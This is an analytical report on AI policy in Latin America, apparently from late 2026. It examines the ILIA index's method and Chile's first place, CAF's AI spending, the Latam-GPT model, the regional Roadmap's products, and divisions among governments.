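Uruguay scored more than ten points above Colombia, so the top group does not depend on the exact cutoff. The lower cutoff is less secure, since Trinidad and Tobago cleared it by half a point.

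According to TeleSemana, 17 of the 20 countries (85%) have national AI strategies, but only Brazil and Colombia have budgets for them. The 2025 edition counted nine strategies among 19 countries and described the problem as a lot of planning and little action. The increase is so large for one year that the two editions probably counted differently, perhaps because the later one includes drafts. The finding about budgets is probably more reliable. *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* (Corvalán, 2026) also reports that strategies are advancing faster than their funding.

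Even if an AI strategy has no budget, a ministry can pay for its projects from ordinary funds, and Chile plans to do something like this. But without a stated amount, parliament and the public can't easily tell whether the government is spending what the plan requires, and a new minister can more easily let the plan lapse.

Among large firms, 27.6% use AI, compared with 12.8% of medium-sized firms and 6.8% of small ones. Uruguay leads in all three groups. These figures are closer to what ECLAC wants to measure than the "industry" indicator in the 2025 edition, which was based on high-tech employment and manufacturing rather than AI use. Venezuela ranked third in the region on that indicator, though its internet users visited AI websites less than those of any other country with data.

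Sources give two figures for Brazil's share of Latin America's computing power, 87.7% and 92%. TeleSemana uses both in one sentence, 87.7% for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and 92% for the region's total capacity. El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) also uses 92% for processing capacity. In 2025 the index team measured the number of GPUs separately from the calculations they can do per second. The figures therefore most likely mean that Brazil has 87.7% of the region's GPUs and 92% of its computing capacity, which would mean its GPUs are more powerful on average.

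Neither number is likely to cover all the computing in the region. The 2025 data came from academic centres and a public ranking of supercomputers, so it leaves out much of what commercial cloud companies run. Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026* (2026) ranks Argentina first for ordinary processors (CPUs), though that may be relative to population. Brazil dominates only within the region, and Germany has 29 times its capacity.

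The region has made progress on education. Eleven of the 20 countries now include AI in school curricula, up from six of 19 in 2025, and 14 offer doctorates in the field.

### Chile's first place

Chile has come first in all four editions of the index, which its national AI centre, CENIA, helps to produce. CENIA has a conflict of interest because it also helps carry out the Chilean AI policy that the index scores. A high ranking is good publicity for Chile and for CENIA, which depends partly on the government's goodwill.

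In the 2025 index, Chile came second in governance, tenth in cybersecurity and seventeenth in the share of AI research authors who are women, so the results don't look rigged. The more serious worry is that people who know one country's strengths may unintentionally choose measures that suit it.

An error in the 2024 edition provides a test of this. The team had accidentally left measures of participation in leading AI conferences out of the research score. When it put them back, Chile's research score rose from 76.85 to 81.99 and every other country's fell, with Brazil's dropping from 65.70 to 54.72. Research is worth 14% of the total, so restoring the measures added about 2.3 points to Chile's lead over Brazil, which in 2026 was 3 points in total.

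The index includes conference papers, a normal way to judge AI research, but the numbers are small. For the 2025 edition, the team found 68 papers from the region among 24,422 in the main programmes of the conferences it checked. To find authors missing from its main database, the team had a language model flag papers with at least one name that was not of Asian origin, then checked the results by hand. This could miss papers by Brazilians or Peruvians of Japanese or Chinese descent, but only if every author's name was of Asian origin.

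Adjusting for population also helps Chile relative to Brazil. In the 2024 data, Brazil had 17 "unicorns", start-ups worth more than $1 billion, and Chile had two, but Chile had more per person. The adjustment is defensible in an index of how advanced countries are, though it would be a poor choice for measuring where the region's AI industry is located.

The outside indices that ILIA uses offer a partial check:

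| Outside source | Subject | Leader in the region | Chile's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Data Barometer | Data availability, skills and rules | Chile | 1st |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Privacy and data protection | Uruguay | 2nd |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Safety, accuracy and reliability | Brazil | 2nd |
| ITU cybersecurity index | Cybersecurity | Brazil | 10th |

None of these is a general ranking of AI readiness, and the rankings cover only ILIA's 19 countries. They support the view that Chile is one of the region's AI leaders, but give less support to the idea that it is clearly ahead of Brazil and Uruguay.

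The producers have safeguards. An advisory committee of 70 people from 18 countries helps to collect data and check results. In August 2025 its members had ten days to comment on the draft. The committee belongs to CENIA, but members from other countries have reason to object if their own country's score looks too low. The producers also publish their weights and disclose their mistakes.

The 2024 edition contained serious mistakes, which Soto and colleagues blame on manual work in spreadsheets. For example, a shifted column caused Colombia's number of unicorns to be divided by Chile's population. Correcting the mistakes lowered the regional average from 42.08 to 39.24, but only Bolivia dropped in the ranking, from 16th to 18th. The team has since moved much of the work to code.

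The table of corrected unicorn scores still has problems. It gives Uruguay 52.84 points for zero unicorns and Brazil about half of what the formula implies. These figures may have come from another column, and they would change a country's total score by a few tenths of a point at most. Costa Rica's country profile contains three paragraphs about Argentina. The volume also carries a notice that it has not had editorial review, which is a weakness in a document that ministries use to make policy.

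Outside criticism of the method appears scarce. Newspapers mostly report their own country's rank, as in Murillo's *Costa Rica mantiene quinto lugar en índice regional de IA* (2026) and La Estrella de Panamá's *¿Qué lugar ocupa Panamá en inteligencia artificial?* (2026).

### Comparing one year with another

The index is not well suited to showing whether a country is improving. Soto and colleagues changed the indicators and criteria between 2024 and 2025, and they warn in the 2025 profiles that scores from the two years are not directly comparable. They nevertheless describe Chile's total as having improved by 0.37 points. Salazar Gaitán (2026), in *Colombia se mantiene cuarta en adopción de inteligencia artificial en la región*, reports that Colombia gained a point between 2025 and 2026.

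Chile's 2025 total is 0.37 points above its corrected 2024 score, but applying the 2024 weights to its 2025 indicators gives about 68.5, which is 1.7 points below it. In 2024, the adoption score was 60% industry and 40% government. In 2025 the team added generative AI and web traffic, on which Chile does well, and weighted the four equally. It also added data protection, where Chile has full marks, to the regulation score.

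The method changed again in 2026. According to TeleSemana, that year's edition added the affordability of paid AI tools and measured computing and professional skills more broadly. A one-point gain like Colombia's could therefore easily come from the change in method. Large changes in rank are more informative, if one checks what caused them. CENIA and ECLAC could make the trend much clearer by recalculating earlier editions with the current indicators and weights.

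## What has been funded, delivered and criticised

An index can record that a country adopted a strategy, but not whether the summits, CAF or ECLAC contributed to that decision. The money the sponsors spent, the products they finished and the history of particular laws are better evidence of their influence.

### What CAF has spent on AI

CAF's largest digital pledge covers more than AI. In September 2026, Díaz-Granados announced more than $12 billion over five years for projects with significant digital components, twice the previous amount, as News Millenium's *CAF convoca a América Latina y el Caribe a definir su papel* (2026) reports. The programme includes help for public bodies that want to use AI safely, as well as internet connections, data centres, cybersecurity and support for small firms. The announcement gave no separate figure for AI. In May, CAF (2026) had promised $10 billion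 for regional integration, including digital connectivity. Some projects may count towards both pledges, so adding them together could overstate the total.

The sums published for AI alone are far smaller.

| AI work | Published sum |
|---|---|
| Studies for AI computing centres, starting with Chile and the Dominican Republic | $1.5 million, shared with another funder |
| Latam-GPT, a regional language model | $250,000 |
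| An AI project in one city | Up to $50,000 |
| Advice on Colombia's AI policy, from 2019 | None known |
| Guide to designing AI policy | None known |
| Summits, Working Group and Roadmap products | None known |
| Support for ILIA | None known |

The computing studies began in September 2023, a month before the Santiago summit. CAF's partner was the Multilateral Cooperation Center for Development Finance (MCDF), which gives grants for preparing infrastructure projects. BNamericas' *CAF unveils investments for telemedicine, submarine cable and AI* puts the cost at $1.5 million. MCDF's chief executive called its contribution a donation, according to CAF (2023), so CAF did not fund the studies alone.

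The following July, CAF's *Pre-feasibility Study and Project Design for High Performance Computing Centers (HPC)* (2024) invited consultants to bid for up to $800,000 of this work. They were to estimate the economic impact of such centres, plan one for each of the two countries and prepare an investment proposal that CAF and others could finance. It is normal for a development bank to use a small grant to prepare for a much larger loan, but the invitation doesn't show that CAF has made the loan.

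CAF's undated call *Implementación de un proyecto para el uso estratégico de datos* offered a more modest grant, along with expert advice, to a city that had already piloted an AI project and could put it into practice within six months. At a meeting in Cartagena, CAF (2024) also said it was designing "financial instruments" for national and local AI projects, but gave no amounts.

The three published sums total about $1.8 million, including MCDF's share. CAF's real spending on AI must be higher, because it also pays for staff, summits and consultants. But the known amounts are ordinary for technical cooperation. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) approved $650,000 for similar regional work in July 2025, according to its *Supporting the Advancement of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025).

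### Latam-GPT

CENIA presented Latam-GPT on 10 February 2026 with CAF, Chile's government and Amazon Web Services, according to Access Partnership's *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model* (2026). Latam-GPT is a language model like those behind ChatGPT, but CENIA wants companies and public bodies to build services on it rather than the public to chat with it directly.

Rivero (2026) explains in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* that CENIA built LatamGPT from Llama 3.1, a model by the American company Meta. CENIA used more than eight terabytes of material from 20 Latin American countries and Spain. Meta had released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so it was already a year and a half old when LatamGPT launched.

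Accounts of Latam-GPT's funding differ. Euronews (2026) and Marca Chile (2026), the country's promotional site, put the total at about $550,000 and say it came mainly from CAF. Rivero gives about $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF, which is the same total but makes CAF the smaller contributor. The AFP report in Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* (2026) names CAF and CENIA's own resources as the main sources, which fits Rivero's split, so CAF probably paid a little under half.

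CENIA developed the first version of the model on Amazon's cloud and planned to train later ones on a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá, in northern Chile. In October 2026, though, the model was running on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports that Microsoft will provide $250,000 of computing credits until February 2027. CAF gave the same amount in cash. The agreement doesn't specify the terms on which others may use, change or reuse the model, which its makers call open.

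Alejandro Barros, an engineering professor at the University of Chile, told AFP that with such a small budget Latam-GPT has "no chance" against the major models. Rivero, who works at Argentina's national research council, says that large companies can cheaply adapt their own models to the region. He also doubts that governments will keep paying after elections, citing a fibre-optic network that the South American bloc UNASUR announced in 2009 and never built. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* likewise argues that the region's independence in AI will depend on the political will to invest for the long term.

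Soto defends the project on the grounds that the region's academics have had few chances to work closely with large models, which he compares to studying magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. Rivero largely agrees, and sees more value in the skills and research networks than in competing with Silicon Valley. He also mentions indigenous languages, which commercial firms may neglect, though CENIA trained the first version mainly in Spanish and Portuguese.

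The model's users matter most if the aim is to build skills and useful services. Digevo, a Chilean company, planned to use it to build customer service programs for airlines and shops, and CENIA and Microsoft plan case studies in education, health and public services, but these projects are still mostly at the planning stage.

### The eleven products of the first Roadmap

Governments gave themselves 12 months from October 2024 to finish most of the Roadmap's eleven products. Public accounts of the third summit do not confirm that they finished any. Some may exist as internal drafts or on a ministry's website, so "unconfirmed" in the table does not mean nobody did the work.

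| Product | Status | Nearest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Map of AI rules | Unconfirmed | None known |
| Method for drafting and supervising regulation, with annual reports on UNESCO's tools | Unconfirmed as a regional product | Many countries have published their own readiness reports |
| Mechanism against disinformation | Unconfirmed | Governments agreed on a new group of specialists in 2026 |
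| AI literacy framework | Unconfirmed | The second Roadmap includes an open course on AI skills |
| Workshops for leaders | Unconfirmed | None known |
| Exchanges and guide on gender | Unconfirmed | The second Roadmap includes training on gender in public policy |
| Study of racism in public security | Unconfirmed | None known |
| Guide to AI for disasters and conservation | Unconfirmed | None known |
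| Study of AI's environmental risks | Unconfirmed | None known |
| Study of computing demand | Unconfirmed | CAF sought bids for a related study before governments adopted the Roadmap |
| Recommendations on training data | Unconfirmed | The second Roadmap includes a standard for data infrastructure |

Four of the eleven items closely resemble items in the second Roadmap. Governments may have run out of time and renamed the work, or they may have finished a first stage and moved on, as they had planned to do with the map of AI rules, which was meant to inform later Roadmaps. The disinformation item looks more like a restart, because the new group, which includes academics and international organisations, has much the same job as the subgroup planned in 2024.

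It is also easy to give the Roadmap too much credit for CAF's computing study. The study covers much of the same ground as the regional study of computing demand, but CAF and MCDF agreed to it a year before the Montevideo summit, so the Roadmap did not cause it. If CAF publishes the results, they could still reasonably count towards the Roadmap.

The Working Group could easily settle most of this. It was to agree on a timeline with milestones under the plan of the Ministerial and High-Level Authorities Summit on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Publishing that timeline and its twice-yearly reviews would show which products were late, which had changed and which nobody had started.

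### Effects on national policy

The Dominican ethics code has the most visible link to a summit, because Fernández reported that the government announced it at the Santo Domingo meeting. The summit therefore affected at least the timing of the announcement. Showing that it also affected the content would require finding provisions that came from the UNESCO Recommendation or the Working Group. The code should count as a result only once the government has issued the promised decree.

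The Santiago summit's influence on Chile's AI bill is harder to judge. Chile's government introduced the bill in the first half of 2024, some months after ministers at the summit had agreed to consider whether they needed new legal frameworks. The same government had organised the summit, so the bill and the declaration may reflect the same priorities. According to Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, the bill was still before Congress in June 2026. It would place stronger duties on high-risk uses and let firms test new products in supervised "sandboxes".

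Brazil's Congress had not passed its main AI bill by then either. The president of its Senate introduced the bill in May 2023, five months before the first summit, so the summits can't have prompted it. Peru's AI law also dates from 2023, before the Santiago meeting. The lawyers Deslandes interviewed say the region's general approach is inspired by Europe, with duties that depend on a system's risk. The EU's influence on these laws is better documented than that of UNESCO or CAF.

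CAF's advice to Colombia is a more direct link, and it began before the summits. From 2019, CAF helped the government carry out its AI policy (CAF, 2021). It then supported a mission of international experts, led by Sandra Cortesi of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, to plan the next steps. Colombia is now one of only two countries in the index whose AI strategies have budgets. However, the IDB and the World Bank also supported the mission, and years of ordinary Colombian politics came between the advice and the budget.

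UNESCO can point to its readiness assessments. Academic and civil society groups compiled the tally in their position paper for the UN, published in English as Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026). Drawing on work by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, they count eight reports published since April 2025, in addition to six that other countries had already completed. The eight come from:

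- Colombia, Ecuador, Paraguay and Peru
- Antigua and Barbuda, Cuba, Curaçao and Jamaica.

Most of the region's larger countries have gone through UNESCO's assessment. UNESCO offers it worldwide, so some of these governments would probably have done it without the summits. The reports identify problems but do not fix them, and the groups ask governments to carry out the recommendations.

The ILIA index has had a clearer effect on other organisations' documents. The first Roadmap cites the index's 2023 edition as evidence that the region has few computing centres, just before proposing the study of demand. The IDB's *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* uses the index's three groups of countries to describe how far governments have got with AI. Both show officials using the index to decide what to work on, though neither is a change in national law.

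### Critics and the organisers' reply

Lecumberry and Benotti, the two academics SciDev.Net interviewed, have different concerns. Lecumberry is concerned about the missing reference to sovereignty and also wants better digital literacy, so that people can recognise abuses and think critically about AI. The planned skills course would help with digital literacy if enough people take it.

In *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, Benotti warns that AI tools could make thinking more uniform, erase the region's historical memory and make false claims look credible if schools and news organisations adopt them without much thought. She also says that experienced technology workers are under more pressure because employers expect AI to make them more productive. A course for citizens would not deal with either problem. Schools would need to check tools before buying them, perhaps with UNESCO's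 Ethical Impact Assessment, and workers would need labour policies, which the Roadmap largely lacks.

The position paper brings together 30 organisations from ten countries, along with wider regional and international bodies. They count the summits and the Roadmap among the region's strengths, but their demands go much further than the declarations. They want governments to:

- give civil society a binding role, with the power to request audits when risks are serious
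- ban uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights
- ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI
- fund shared computing and independent auditors.

They suggest combining public money, development banks and contributions from the companies that build the most advanced models, so that the work doesn't stop when a foreign donor's project ends. CAF would be an obvious lender for the computing centres. Auditors are harder to finance with a loan because they produce no revenue.

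These critics worked on the paper at a summit event that UNESCO co-organised and the Dominican government supported, according to Globethics' *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). That gave them a hearing with the people who run the process, but not the binding role they asked for.

By contrast, Andrea Saffie, a partner at a Santiago law firm, told Deslandes that extensive European-style duties could overwhelm regulators with few resources and drive innovation into the informal economy. Chile's Transparency Council also warned against "excessive or premature regulation" when the Chilean bill appeared, though it was concerned about opaque systems in government too. The disagreement is partly about money, because strict rules make more sense if a country can pay people to enforce them, and the known spending on AI policy wouldn't pay for many inspectors.

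Burbano accepts part of the criticism. She told SciDev.Net that AI often spreads faster than institutions can regulate it, which puts women, indigenous and Afro-Caribbean communities, informal workers and children at particular risk. She expects the second Roadmap to produce practical tools for designing and evaluating rules, and doesn't think responsible governance has to slow innovation. She measures success by how many countries turn commitments into policy, and by that measure the results so far are modest. The Dominican code would be a good first example if the government carries it through.

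In September, Díaz-Granados offered a different defence, again arguing that the region should act as a bloc because no country in it can influence global AI rules on its own. This is plausible, and it would justify the summits even if they changed few national laws, but it depends on the region's countries agreeing with each other.

### Overlapping forums

Colombia held its own ministerial summit on AI in Cartagena in August 2024, eight weeks before the one in Montevideo. In MinTIC's *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias para la Gobernanza* (2024), 17 countries acknowledged the Santiago process, looked forward to Montevideo and stressed the need to avoid duplication. Most of their commitments are to exchange information and good practice. One aim was to prepare a regional contribution to the UN's Global Digital Compact, which was due in September, so there was some reason not to wait for Montevideo.

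The text also recommends two assessments of a country's readiness for AI, one by UNESCO and one by the UN Development Programme. Ministries can also choose among CAF's guide to designing AI policy, the IDB's reference model for the public sector, and Clavijo (2026), *Guía de implementación de proyectos de inteligencia artificial en el sector público*, which ECLAC published under a German cooperation programme. The IDB has begun its own regional dialogue on AI policy, which likewise seeks a common roadmap. None of these is a waste in itself, but a ministry with three people working on AI may spend much of its time on meetings and questionnaires.

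The European Union's dialogues with the region, which overlap less than their titles suggest, took place in Cartagena in November 2023, Montevideo in March 2024 and Santiago in November 2024. The last one ended the day before ECLAC's eLAC conference began in the same city. The EU-LAC Digital Alliance's *Operational takeaways on AI* (2024) lists possible, non-binding joint activities, the countries interested in each and ECLAC's role in coordinating them. The activities include support for ILIA, workshops on the EU's AI law and wider monitoring of AI incidents in the region through the OECD, which would start to fill a gap left by the ethics summits.

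The EU has also put more money into computing. EEAS's *High Performance Computing* describes a network that will link supercomputers in Europe and Latin America, with up to €6 million from the EU, up to €1 million from Spain and about €8 million from Brazil. CENIA is a partner, but CAF isn't listed as one. The network and CAF's study could complement each other, since the network would make better use of existing machines while the study is about building new centres, particularly as the study includes the Dominican Republic, which isn't in the network's first stage.

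### The split in Madrid

Spain hosted the launch of another forum, the Ibero-American alliance, in Madrid on 3 November 2026. The alliance aims to promote responsible AI and strengthen the region's digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty. Diario Libre reports that ministers approved it and an accompanying declaration by broad consensus, but Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves.

Argentina and Paraguay had both joined the Cartagena declaration two years earlier, under the same presidents, so a change of government does not explain the split. Both still take part in regional cooperation on AI. Argentina is in the first stage of the EU supercomputing network. Paraguay signed up for most of the EU dialogue's governance activities, and its technology minister attended CAF's digital forum in Santiago in September 2026.

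Argentina has been more selective for longer. It expressed interest in the EU dialogue's computing activities but not in any of its governance activities, and it did not attend the 2024 eLAC conference. It may object to common rules, the language of sovereignty or something else in the Madrid text. Paraguay's record is less consistent with a general objection to governance, so the two governments may have had different reasons.

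Weak AI policy at home doesn't seem to explain their objection to the regional declaration, at least in Argentina's case. Argentina scores 9 points in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's 2026 index, as Globethics cites it, compared with 8 for Chile and 5 for the Dominican Republic.

Signing the Madrid text would probably have had few consequences for the two governments, since it was a political declaration. Their refusal suggests that the region's countries agree more on sharing computers, training people and exchanging experience than on a common political position. That is a problem for Díaz-Granados's argument, because a bloc would need a common position to negotiate over global AI rules.
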